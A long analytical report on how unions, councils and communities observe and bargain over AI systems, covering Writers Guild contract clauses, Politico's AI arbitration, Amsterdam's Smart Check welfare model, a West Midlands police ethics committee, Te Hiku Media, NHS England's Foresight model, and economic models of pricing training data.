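The finding was reassuring and had some practical use. The 2023 contract barred companies from requiring writers to use AI and from paying a lower rewriting fee because a machine wrote the first draft. The meetings gave the guild a way to check whether studios were testing those limits. But in the meetings the guild sees only what the studios choose to show, and a writer on a production may notice something that an executive leaves out. The guild also has a committee that collects members' experiences.

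The 2026 contract kept the meetings and added a notice requirement. Under the Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026), a company must tell the guild in writing if it licenses members' scripts for training a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask for a meeting, also confidential, to discuss the licence, including any payment for writers.

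This addition covers what studios sell to AI developers, which the older clause on how studios use AI did not mention. The duty to report applies only when the licence is paid, the system is open to the public, and the buyer is outside the company's own group. Amazon Studios, which is bound by the contract, would not have to report supplying scripts to Amazon's own AI developers. The clause also sets no deadline and does not require notice before the company signs, so the guild may learn of a licence after the price is fixed.

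The guild also has no right to a share of the money. The contract requires the company to discuss remuneration, "if any", but not to pay it. Writers are in a weaker position here than Norwegian journalists because the studios generally own the copyright in the scripts. The 2023 contract left the courts to decide whether a studio may train AI on scripts it owns, and the guild reserved the right to argue that it may not.

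The half-yearly meetings probably helped the guild understand what it was bargaining over, but no account shows that they led to the licence clause. The guild had a more obvious reason to ask for the clause. Since the strike, it had spent years pressing studio heads to act against AI developers that trained on their scripts without permission, and studios that stopped objecting might well start selling licences to those developers.

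The writers' health fund also needed money, which was more urgent than AI. The Writers Guild of America told members that it had accepted a four-year term, a year longer than before, to secure large increases in the companies' contributions to the fund. Members ratified the contract with 90.38 per cent in favour (Writers Guild of America East, *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP*, 2026). The AI terms therefore last until May 2030. If the guild requests meetings whenever it can, it will have at least eight rounds with each studio before it can next demand new terms, and it may see much that it would like to change.

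### No notice at Politico

Journalists at Politico were entitled to only one of the three kinds of access, and the company failed to provide it. Their first union contract, from 2024, required management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect their duties or could lead to layoffs. AI used in newsgathering also had to meet the company's ethical standards and have human oversight. These details come from the union's account, NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025).

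In August 2024, Politico published live AI summaries of the Democratic National Convention on its homepage without human editing. The union filed a grievance that month, but the company used the feature again for the vice-presidential debate. A second tool, the Capitol AI Report-Builder, wrote 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers and cited the journalists' articles. The union, like readers, learned how the tools performed from their published output.

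An arbitrator ruled on 26 November 2025 that Politico had broken the contract with both tools, having given no notice or chance to bargain. The summaries had contained uncorrected factual errors, and the reports included mistakes that newsroom editors would not have accepted. He concluded that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

That remark attracted attention, but the finding on notice may be more useful to other unions. AI has improved a lot since 2024, so a company could now show an arbitrator a more accurate tool. The company would still break a contract like this one if it introduced the tool without telling the union.

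The ruling left the remedy to further talks, which lasted into 2026. Politico then agreed to close the Report-Builder and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The union won more than the contract had promised, which was a right to notice and bargaining. That right had become more valuable after the breach, when management needed a settlement.

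Winning this way took about 15 months from the first grievance to the ruling, compared with the 60 days the contract allowed for notice. If the journalists had tested the tools during those 60 days, they could have found the errors before subscribers did, and the company might have kept a corrected version of at least one tool.

### When representatives cannot report back

A representative who learns an employer's plans under a confidentiality agreement may be unable to tell the people whose jobs depend on those plans. Members then cannot judge whether their representatives bargained well or have grown too close to management. That suspicion already exists in some unions. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports resistance from ordinary members to leaders who embrace the technology.

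Employers can fairly reply that they could not show unreleased plans without some protection. The Writers Guild meets competing studios one after another, and a studio that expected its plans to reach a rival would share little beyond what it had already told the press.

The guild reports its conclusions but not the details. Deric Hughes, who co-chairs its AI committee, told *Written By* that members were relieved to know the guild was keeping a close eye on developments. The contract's clause on meetings does not waive the guild's right under American labour law to seek information it needs to enforce the AI rules, so a studio cannot treat a private briefing as a substitute for that information.

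German law imposes a narrower duty of secrecy. Works council members must keep business secrets that the employer has expressly marked as confidential, but they can discuss these within the council and may tell colleagues about matters that are not secret. An employer and a union elsewhere could agree on something similar before the first meeting. The nurses in the hospital example need to know whether the rota system penalises sick leave, but they don't need to know what the hospital paid for it.

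Reporting only a conclusion to members works less well when they have to vote. In April 2026, 4,738 writers voted on a contract that fixed their AI terms for four years. The guild told them it had found no AI-written scripts, but the confidentiality agreements kept them from checking what the studios had said about their plans.

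## What have communities been able to see, change or stop?

In Amsterdam, benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to remove some personal data from a welfare model, but could not persuade it to abandon the model. The city abandoned it 20 months later, after a live trial went badly. NHS England paused a health model when doctors' representatives objected. The representatives had learned of the model only after researchers began training it on the records of about 57 million people.

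| Case | What the group saw | When | What it asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | The plan and the data the city meant to use | Design, 2021–22 | An end to the project | The city dropped some data, carried on, and stopped after a pilot |
| "Most serious violence", West Midlands | Methods, claimed precision and intended uses | Late development, 2019–20 | More evidence, then rejection | The developers paused the model |
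| Te Hiku Media, New Zealand | Everything, because it was the developer | From the start | Control of its recordings | It built the model and wrote its own licence |
| Foresight, England | Nothing in advance, by the doctors' account | After training began, 2025 | A pause and a referral to the regulator | NHS England paused the project |

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or turn up at their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment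 To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*.

Benefit recipients had good reason to be wary of Smart Check when Amsterdam first presented it to them in 2021. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

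Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, number of addresses and earlier benefit claims. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56 for investigation. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each characteristic raised or lowered a score. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly.

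The data scientists trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The training data therefore had a far higher share of suspect cases than the group the model would screen. The city also admitted that the labels were partly a matter of opinion.

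### The council objected before the tests

The Participation Council is a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent their interests. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. After hearing the council's objections, staff reduced the number of characteristics and removed some that could introduce bias, such as age.

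In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The council then stopped taking part. It had influenced the design but had no veto, and the city continued the experiment.

The city first tested the model for bias in May 2022, two months after the letter, so council members had judged the model's purpose without knowing how well it worked. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said they had distrusted it from the start. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would have agreed to it and blamed "too much emotion". But people can reasonably object to being scored for suspicion, no matter how accurate the scores are.

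By leaving, the council avoided lending its name to the pilot but lost the chance to question the tests. *Slimme Check* (2024), from the city's research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, still credits the council with valuable input on the algorithm's design and use.

Officials could not easily have guessed the council's views. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research which found that people who do not receive benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI, even when researchers reward them for realistic estimates. Offering a hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly.

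### Choosing a measure of fairness

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. These results are for the first model, and Lighthouse Reports obtained them from the city.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
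| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose the second row as its test of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, the model was biased against people without Dutch nationality, whom it wrongly flagged about 30 per cent more often than Dutch nationals. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women.

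The third row shows the opposite pattern, with flags on Dutch applicants more likely to be mistakes. Both results can be true because staff had judged a larger share of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating. When groups differ like this, making a model fairer on one measure makes it less fair on another. Someone has to decide which kind of mistake matters more, and benefit recipients are at least as qualified to do so as data scientists.

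The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few developers do. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training data. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between non-Western nationality and suspect applications, and the gap on the city's chosen measure almost disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

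The city then described the model in the Dutch Algorithm Register, where governments tell the public about their algorithms. The city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and that it picked out applications better than a member of staff.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city for nearly two years, saw the plan in February 2023 and was appalled. He wrote to officials that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular districts. The elected city council did not hear about the project until the following month. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said that councillors were "being informed", although the city had been working on the model for years.

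### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city used the model to score nearly 1,600 real applications, and people it flagged could now face an investigation. Published accounts disagree about whether caseworkers also screened these applications. The Pulitzer Center describes a caseworker reviewing each one, whereas Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier performance.

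The city had built the model to reduce investigations, but the model led to more of them and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed, so that it now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low, a problem the city could have fixed by raising it. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may account for part of it because the pilot was small. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men. At a rate 22 per cent higher, it would have wrongly flagged about 98 women, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. The model may have wrongly flagged more people than this example assumes, which would make chance a less likely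 explanation.

### Who stopped Smart Check?

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm that "contained enormous bias", and that others would have been right to criticise him.

The timing suggests that the pilot mattered far more than the council. The city kept working on the model for more than a year after the council asked it to stop, but abandoned it within three months of the pilot ending. If the pilot's results had been good, the city would probably have continued over the council's objections.

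Even after these results, De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Groot Wassink had to decide whether he could defend that, and the council and de Zwart had already argued against it. Their opposition may have made a bad result more politically damaging for him, but no account reports that he gave the council's letter as a reason for his decision.

Van der Vliet was not surprised by the outcome, as her group had opposed the pilot partly because it might discriminate. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. Caseworkers are screening applicants again, although the city had found their screening to be biased. The city has postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process several times. Van der Vliet and other advocates would rather the city had worked on low benefits and the paperwork that recipients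 face.

### The West Midlands ethics committee

Since 2019 a committee has given advice on models under development to West Midlands Police, one of England's largest forces, and to the elected commissioner who oversees it. Its members include academics, lay people and police representatives. The commissioner used a specialist agency to reach ethnic minority applicants, and says most of the first members came from, lived in or worked in the region. Even so, the committee is closer to a panel of experts than to a group representing the people the police might investigate.

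The committee can advise the police to approve a project, change it, provide more information or drop it, but the police don't have to follow its advice. It publishes most of its papers and minutes, so an outsider can follow a model from one meeting to the next, which nobody can do for the Norwegian meetings on Mímir.

In November 2019 the committee considered "most serious violence", a model from the National Data Analytics Solution, a Home Office project led by West Midlands Police. The model scored people already known to the police on how likely they were to commit their first serious violent offence with a gun or knife within two years. It used records of crimes, custody and organised crime groups, as well as intelligence reports. The developers left out ethnicity, gender and location.

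The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) gave the committee details of the model's data and method, and the results of a test on later records. The model's precision, the share of people it picked out who did commit the offence, was 54 per cent in the West Midlands and 74 per cent in West Yorkshire. Its prediction was therefore wrong for nearly half of the people it picked out in the West Midlands. The developers thought the model nearly ready for use and argued that wrong forecasts would have "minimal impact on individual rights".

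Committee members were not convinced that 54 per cent was good enough. One member also urged the developers to start public engagement, according to a record of questions and replies from March 2020 (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2020). The developers agreed that this model needed it, but suspected it would have to wait until the Covid-19 crisis eased.

### A flaw in the code

By July 2020 the developers had found a flaw in their code. They wrote in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution Submission to the WMP Ethics Committee* (2020) that the true precision was "significantly lower" than they had told the committee, which had been debating whether 54 per cent was enough.

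The developers fixed the flaw and proposed a different model, which would predict any serious violence, with or without a weapon, whether a first offence or not. They suggested using it alongside the force's existing ways of choosing people for intervention. In an early test on past data, an existing method picked out 65 people, of whom 24 committed serious violence within two years. The model rated 29 of the 65 as an elevated risk, and 13 of those offended. Selecting only those 29 would have raised precision from 37 to 45 per cent, but officers who concentrated on them would have paid less attention to 11 of the 24 future offenders.

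The committee voted unanimously to advise rejection. Its minutes (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, *Ethics Committee*, 2020) record that the developers had not explained how the model would improve decisions, why its accuracy was sufficient, or how they would protect young people from harmful interventions. Members had raised these concerns before. One felt that the developers were pushing the project forward "no matter what", and several others agreed.

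By November 2021 the model was on hold, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2022). The committee deserves more credit for this than Amsterdam's council does for the end of Smart Check. The developers had repaired the flaw and wanted to continue when the committee told them to stop. A police representative later told researchers that the force had shelved the project partly because of the committee.

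### What research found about the committee

The main study of the committee's influence, *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024), draws on 26 interviews and an examination of minutes and two police tools. It is not fully independent, because Marion Oswald chairs the committee and Claire Paterson-Young is a member. However, colleagues with no direct link to the committee analysed the interviews with its members and the force's data scientists.

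They found that the committee had changed several models. For example, one model predicted which offenders would turn to more harmful crime, and the force removed from it the records of stop-and-searches that had found nothing. When the committee asked whether other data in the model could reveal ethnicity, the data scientists ran a test and reported that the data could not. Staff also began to anticipate the committee's questions before bringing it a project. One police representative complained that finished tools were unused while staff waited for permission that the committee had no power to give.

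The committee did less well at involving the public. Most of the community representatives Oswald and colleagues interviewed did not know it existed, and one doubted the researchers had spoken to anybody who had read the minutes. The researchers also found that the minutes do not systematically record whether the police followed the committee's advice.

The committee has tried to involve other groups. It asked the developers of a model meant to detect modern slavery to set up an advisory group that included charities. The developers offered to brief two anti-slavery networks and ask for feedback. A committee member objected that briefings were not in the spirit of the advice, and the committee called for far more engagement. But it still advised approval with minor amendments, which left it little to bargain with.

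### Te Hiku Media owns the recordings

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, built its own speech recognition model to transcribe its archive of Māori speech, so it did not need an invitation to observe the model's development. In 2018 it asked the community to read phrases aloud, and about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech in ten days, as Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2022. Te Hiku trained the model on these recordings.

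Te Hiku also wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. Anyone who wants the data must respect Māori values, keep to what the speakers consented to and pass benefits back to the Māori people. Te Hiku can therefore refuse a request, whereas Amsterdam's council could only write a letter. Te Hiku turned down an American company that wanted to buy recordings.

To gain this kind of control, Te Hiku needed engineers, money and speakers who trusted it. A group of welfare applicants could hardly build a rival to the city's screening system. Individual speakers still depend on the broadcaster to make good decisions for them. According to Hao, no other organisation had used the licence as of 2022, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce it.

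The licence also covers only what Te Hiku holds. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model, and listed 1,381 hours of Māori audio in its training data. Te Hiku objected publicly the next year and asked where the recordings had come from and who had agreed to their use. Te Hiku could keep its own archive out of other companies' models but could not stop them from collecting Māori speech elsewhere.

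### Doctors learn about Foresight

Foresight is a model that predicts a patient's next medical event from earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it inside NHS England's secure data system on records from about 57 million people, after removing names and other identifying details. Ball (2025) reports in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that they built it on Llama 2, a language model from Meta.

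The universities announced the project on 7 May 2025. The British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said they had not known that the NHS was using family doctors' records, collected for Covid-19 research, to train an AI model. Their joint IT committee wrote to NHS England that month to question whether this was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. The committee asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the data protection regulator, as RCGP (2025) explains. NHS England paused the project in early June.

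The researchers believed that exceptions to data protection rules made during the pandemic covered Foresight because it was for research related to Covid-19, according to the Dutch magazine ICT&health. The Norwegian library had also relied on a rule for research, but rights holders there knew about the experiments from the start. Inviting doctors in a similar way might have brought out their objection before anyone trained Foresight.

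The doctors succeeded within weeks, while Amsterdam's council had failed over many months. Legal responsibility probably explains much of the difference. Family doctors are data controllers, which makes them legally responsible for how others use their patients' records, and NHS England needs their cooperation for future projects. When they ask whether a use is lawful, they are harder to ignore than benefit recipients who object.

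Little seems to have changed since. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, an undated page, describes the research as "currently paused", and there is no public ruling on whether the training was lawful. The pause can't undo the training already done, but it could still affect whether more data is added. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) reports that one of the lead researchers hoped to add clinicians' notes, blood tests and scans. Free-text notes could make it much easier to recognise a patient.

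Family doctors have since made the same complaint about the Single Patient Record, a planned national system. In BMA (2026), their committee chair said the committee had no part in discussions about the system's form or who would have access to it.

Doctors are also not the patients whose records the researchers used. Developers often choose representatives who are easy to reach. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 AI projects that involved outsiders and found that researchers usually did the recruiting, and mostly chose people who would use the system or had produced its data. The developers of one tool for healthcare workers left out patients, who were harder to involve and less directly connected to the tool.

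### Which faults did observers find?

Lay observers were best at noticing faults that were visible in a plan. Amsterdam's council objected to the use of age, and the doctors asked whether the NHS had permission to use the records. The West Midlands committee asked what officers would do to the people a model selected, which its developers had not worked out. None of these points required access to code or results, so the observers could raise them before training began if somebody told them about the project.

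Only testing revealed how the models behaved. The council had feared discrimination, but nobody could have predicted from a list of 15 characteristics that Smart Check would first disadvantage men and foreigners and then women and Dutch nationals. In the West Midlands, the committee's questions about precision did not expose the flaw in the code. The force's data scientists also dropped a model meant to predict violence from reports of community tension, because their own analysis showed it would not work. The committee praised them and had no advice.

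Observers can overlook a problem even when a test has found it. The model for predicting more harmful crime had been in use for some time when an internal evaluation, covering September 2021 to April 2022, found that it had 92 per cent accuracy but only 38 per cent precision. For example, if 54 of 1,000 offenders went on to more harmful crime, a model with those figures could flag about 41 of them, along with 66 people who did not. Its accuracy would still be high because most of the 1,000 did not go on to commit such a crime and were not flagged. The committee received the evaluation in November 2022, but Oswald and colleagues found no comment on the fall in precision in the minutes of that meeting or later ones.

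A good question may also change nothing. In September 2025 the committee, by then called the ethics panel, asked whether the force would train officers to use Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. A senior officer replied that the force had a policy and was still assessing its training needs, according to The JC, a British Jewish newspaper. Weeks later, the force produced an intelligence report that included a football match Copilot had invented, and used the report to justify banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a game in Birmingham. The chief constable told MPs that the force had not used AI, then apologised in January 2026.

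In Amsterdam, neither the council nor the city's tests found that Smart Check wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants. The reweighting that helped migrants widened this gap. Lighthouse Reports discovered the gap after the project had ended, and the city confirmed that it had never checked whether applicants had children. A test for this gap would have been easy to run, since the city later produced the figures at the journalists' request. After the childcare benefits scandal, benefit recipients might well have thought to ask for one, but their council had left two months before the first bias test.

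## Does observing first lead to a better bargain?

Observing a model's development helps a group most when it can refuse the developer's offer and the refusal would hurt the developer. A group without that power may learn what its data is worth and still get no more for it. Research on farm prices, wage talks and company boards mostly fits this pattern, although none of it concerned AI.

### Why a good deal can fail

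Suppose a developer wants a collection of regional newspapers for its next model. The collection is worth either 100 or 40 to the developer (in thousands of euros, say), with equal odds, and only the developer knows which. Consenting would cost the owners 20, because some subscribers would use the chatbot instead. Both sides would gain from any price between 20 and what the collection is worth to the developer, so in principle they should always reach a deal.

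The owners can't find out the value by asking, however, because a developer that values the collection at 100 has an incentive to say 40. Suppose the owners name one price, which the developer can only accept or reject. If they ask for 40, the developer always accepts, and they gain 20 after their costs. If they ask for 100, they gain 80 when the collection is worth that much to the developer and nothing otherwise. The two cases are equally likely, so they gain 40 on average. They therefore do better by asking for 100, even though they lose the deal half the time.

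Those lost deals are a waste, since a price of 30 would have left each side 10 better off. But if the developer expected the owners to return with a lower price after a refusal, it would refuse to pay 100 and wait, even when the collection was worth that much.

Owners who have seen the value ask for 100 or 40 to match it, so they always reach a deal. They gain 80 or 20, an average of 50, which is 10 more than from a blind offer.

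The owners would also do well if nobody had tested the data. A developer willing to take the risk would then pay up to 70, the average of the two values, so the owners could ask for 70 and gain 50 without observing anything. They are at a disadvantage only when the developer has experimented privately before negotiating.

### When the developer makes the only offer

If the developer names the price instead, it offers 20, whatever the collection is worth. That just covers the owners' costs, so they may as well accept, but they gain nothing. Owners who have observed the collection's value know how much the developer keeps, which can be as much as 80, but they would be no better off turning the offer down.

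The right to say no still protects affected groups, because without it the developer could take the data for nothing and leave them 20 worse off. But they can profit from what they have learned only if they can refuse an offer that covers their costs and expect a better one. They also need a buyer with money, which the Norwegian book organisations still lack for the agreement they negotiated.

*Asymmetric Information and Middleman Margins* (Mitra, Mookherjee and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that tested a similar situation with potato farmers in West Bengal, India. In 2008 the researchers randomly divided 72 villages into three groups of 24. In the first group, research staff phoned four farmers in each village every day with the previous day's wholesale price. In the second, a local shopkeeper or phone-booth owner posted the price in public. Farmers in the third received no price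 information. The farmers sold more than 90 per cent of their marketed potatoes to traders in their own village, for less than half the wholesale price.

Knowing the wholesale price did not raise the average price that farmers received. Traders offered more to farmers who had learned that the wholesale price was high and less to those who had learned that it was low, so farmers' prices followed the wholesale market more closely. A farmer who refused the village trader could usually only take the potatoes to another middleman at a small local market, because wholesale buyers did not want to deal with small sellers. Mitra and colleagues note that earlier research found that price information raised average prices in parts of India where farmers can sell directly to wholesale buyers.

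A single author negotiating with a single developer is in much the same position as the farmers. If anything, the farmers had better information, because potatoes have a daily market price and there is no quoted price for what a novel adds to a model. Knowing exact prices did little for farmers who had few other buyers, so rough test scores are unlikely to do more for an author who has no other buyer.

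### The developer chooses the test

A developer that runs the experiment decides what the owners see. Suppose it can always find some test on which the newspapers add little. Owners who believe the result ask for 40 every time and gain 20, half of what they would have gained by asking without seeing a result. Owners who suspect a trick ignore the result and ask for 100, and the developer can't convince them when a low result is honest.

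The developer can produce a low figure without cheating. If de la Rosa and colleagues had run only the warm-start comparison in Mímir, they could have truthfully reported that the extra text made little difference.

The choice of benchmark also matters. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 text collections to test how well small experiments predict which collection will produce the better large model. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, they could predict this reliably with about a hundred-thousandth of the computing needed for the largest runs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they could predict little until they used partly trained versions of the largest models. A developer that ran a small experiment and tested it only on BoolQ would probably find no dependable difference between two collections, and could honestly say so.

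Observers therefore need to know the tests before the results arrive, and preferably to have a say in choosing them.

### The measurement is noisy

Even a test run honestly can give the wrong answer. When Magnusson and colleagues compared two collections of training text using models of 150 million parameters, they picked the one that was better at 1 billion parameters about 80 per cent of the time. Chance also affected the scores, with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points for some collections when they repeated one of the largest runs with a different random start and order of text.

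Suppose the newspaper owners see a test that is right 80 per cent of the time. When it indicates a value of 100, they ask for 100, and the developer accepts four times out of five, for an average gain of 64. When it indicates 40, they ask for 40 and are certain to gain 20, because asking for 100 in the hope that the test was wrong would gain them only 16 on average. The two results are equally likely, so the owners gain 42 on average. If the test were right less than 75 per cent of the time, they would do best to ask for 100 whatever it showed, and observing would add nothing.

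The owners name the price in every row below.

| What the owners know | Chance of a deal | Owners' average gain | Developer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 40 | 0 |
| A test that is right 80% of the time | 90% | 42 | 6 |
| The true value | 100% | 50 | 0 |

The developer gains only from the noisy test, because the owners sometimes ask for 40 when the collection is worth 100, so it has little reason to pay for a more accurate one. If valuable collections are rare, it may even prefer no observers. Suppose one collection in five is worth 100 and the rest are worth 40. Owners who can't tell which kind they have do best to ask for a safe 40. The developer then gains 12 on average, all of which would go to the owners if they knew the true value.

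The 80 per cent figure should not be applied directly to a real negotiation. It describes how often small models ranked whole collections correctly, which is easier than pricing one publisher's archive, and the largest models in the study had only a seventh as many parameters as Mímir's. But Magnusson and colleagues often got better predictions from small models when they measured the probability a model gave to the right answer instead of counting its right answers. This way, they could predict the better collection more than 80 per cent of the time on several well-known benchmarks, with 0.01 per cent of the computing used to train the largest models. Observers could ask for those probabilities along with the scores, and for at least one repeat of any run that will affect the price.

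### A result can lower a group's claim

In the newspaper example, learning bad news helps the owners. If they find out that the collection is worth 40, they ask for 40 and gain 20, whereas they would have lost the deal by demanding 100 without knowing its value. But a poor enough result can rule out any deal, which Norway's novelists had reason to fear when fiction lowered the average score.

Groups that negotiate together face a further risk. Suppose a developer would pay up to 140 for newspapers and novels together, and nobody has measured their value separately. The newspaper publishers and the novelists might agree to take 70 each. An experiment then shows that the newspapers are worth 100 and the novels 40. The publishers can now demand 100, which leaves the novelists with 40. The developer still pays 140, so the measurement has only moved 30 from the novelists to the publishers.

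A group that expects a poor result from the experiments has good reason to agree on how to divide the money before they begin. It could also base its claim on something the experiments do not measure, such as the income its members will lose.

### Early talks and late talks

Before training, the parties can still change almost everything, but they know little about what the data is worth. The Dutch publishers signed with GPT-NL at about this stage and accepted a share of income that nobody could predict. After training, the parties can test the model, but the developer has already spent most of the money and can't recover it, which economists call a sunk cost.

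Sunk costs can strengthen the owners' position. Suppose a model would be worth 160 if trained with the newspapers and 60 without them, and each training run costs 30. Before training, the developer will pay up to 100 for permission. If it trains on the newspapers first and asks afterwards, a licence lets it release the existing model, worth 160. Its alternative is to spend another 30 training a model worth 60, which nets 30, so it will now pay up to 130 for the licence. Waiting has weakened the developer's threat to walk away and raised the most the owners can charge by the cost of one training run.

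This is called the hold-up problem, in which one side invests and the other then demands more because the first cannot undo the investment. A developer that expects this can sign an agreement before training, leave the newspapers out, or use a warm start to make a second training run cheaper. The newspapers that stopped the release of some Mímir models had this kind of leverage, but it was limited because the replacement models performed about as well.

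All this assumes that the owners can stop the release. If they cannot, sunk costs probably weaken their position. By the end of development, a ministry may have announced a launch and companies may have built services on a test version. An advisory committee then has to argue that the model is bad enough to scrap, whereas before training it only had to argue that a different design would be better. The money already spent should not affect the decision, but the officials who approved it may find it hard to write off. In Amsterdam, some staff wanted another year to improve Smart Check even after its pilot had gone badly.

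For a group that can refuse, the best time to negotiate is after the experiments but before the main training run, when the results are known and most of the money is unspent. The Norwegian newspapers signed at roughly this point, after the Mímir experiments and before the library launched models pre-trained on their text. A group that can only persuade should start earlier, while the developer can still change its plans cheaply.

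### Wage talks in Japan and the United States

Companies have sometimes shown employees confidential business figures before bargaining over pay. Large Japanese firms do this in joint committees of managers and employee representatives, who usually come from the union. Takao Kato says these committees discuss everything from basic business policy to working conditions.

*Information Sharing and Collective Bargaining in Japan* (Morishima, 1991) used a 1981 survey of such committees to study their effect on wage talks. Where firms shared more information, the talks were shorter and easier, and unions tended to demand and accept smaller pay rises.

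Whether the unions got a better bargain depends on why they asked for less. Some may have learned that business was poor and avoided a pointless dispute. Others may have seen only the figures that suited management. Firms may also have shared more information with unions that were already moderate, in which case the information changed little. A survey from a single year cannot easily separate these explanations.

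Later research gives some support to the first, more favourable interpretation. *The Nature, Scope and Effects of Joint Labor-Management Committees in Japan*, a 2006 paper based on more than 200 firms, found that productivity was higher where these committees shared a wider range of information. Workers in such firms may have accepted a smaller pay rise from a company that could afford more later, though the paper's finding is about productivity, not pay.

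*Providing Business Information to Production Workers* (Kleiner and Bouillon, 1988) combined a survey of executives at 106 American firms with financial data for 1984. Firms that told production workers more about the company's finances, productivity and standing in the labour market paid higher wages and benefits, but were no more productive. Among firms without a union, those that shared more also had lower profits. This looks like a transfer from shareholders to workers, although firms that pay well may simply be more willing to share information.

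The non-union firms are a difficult case for the view that information mainly helps those who can refuse. But their workers could still change jobs, and learning how their firm compared with others in the labour market may have helped them judge when to threaten to leave.

The two studies give a reason to expect that observing model training first would make talks easier, but they can't be used to predict the price. Both also concern lasting relationships. A company that misleads its union this year will face the same people next year, whereas a developer that needs a single licence has less to lose by misleading the other side. The developer has more reason to be honest if the licence comes up for renewal, as the Norwegian newspapers' does.

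### Worker seats on company boards

The evidence from Germany and Finland is stronger because new laws there gave some firms worker representatives and left similar firms without them. Researchers could therefore compare firms whose worker representation depended on the law rather than on how open they had chosen to be.

Until 1994, workers in every German stock corporation elected at least a third of the supervisory board, which appoints the executives and often has to approve large investments. A reform that year ended the requirement for corporations founded on or after 10 August with 500 or fewer employees, but kept it for older ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compared corporations founded up to two years before and after the cutoff.

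Worker directors have full rights to information and a vote, which is much more than an observer role. Yet corporations with worker directors did not pay measurably more. The estimated effect on pay ranged from 0.4 to 2.3 per cent after allowing for differences between workers, and the main comparisons ruled out an effect above 4 per cent. Workers at these corporations also received no larger a share of productivity gains than workers elsewhere. German unions usually negotiate wages for a whole industry, so the directors had information and a minority of the votes on boards that did not set the basic wage.

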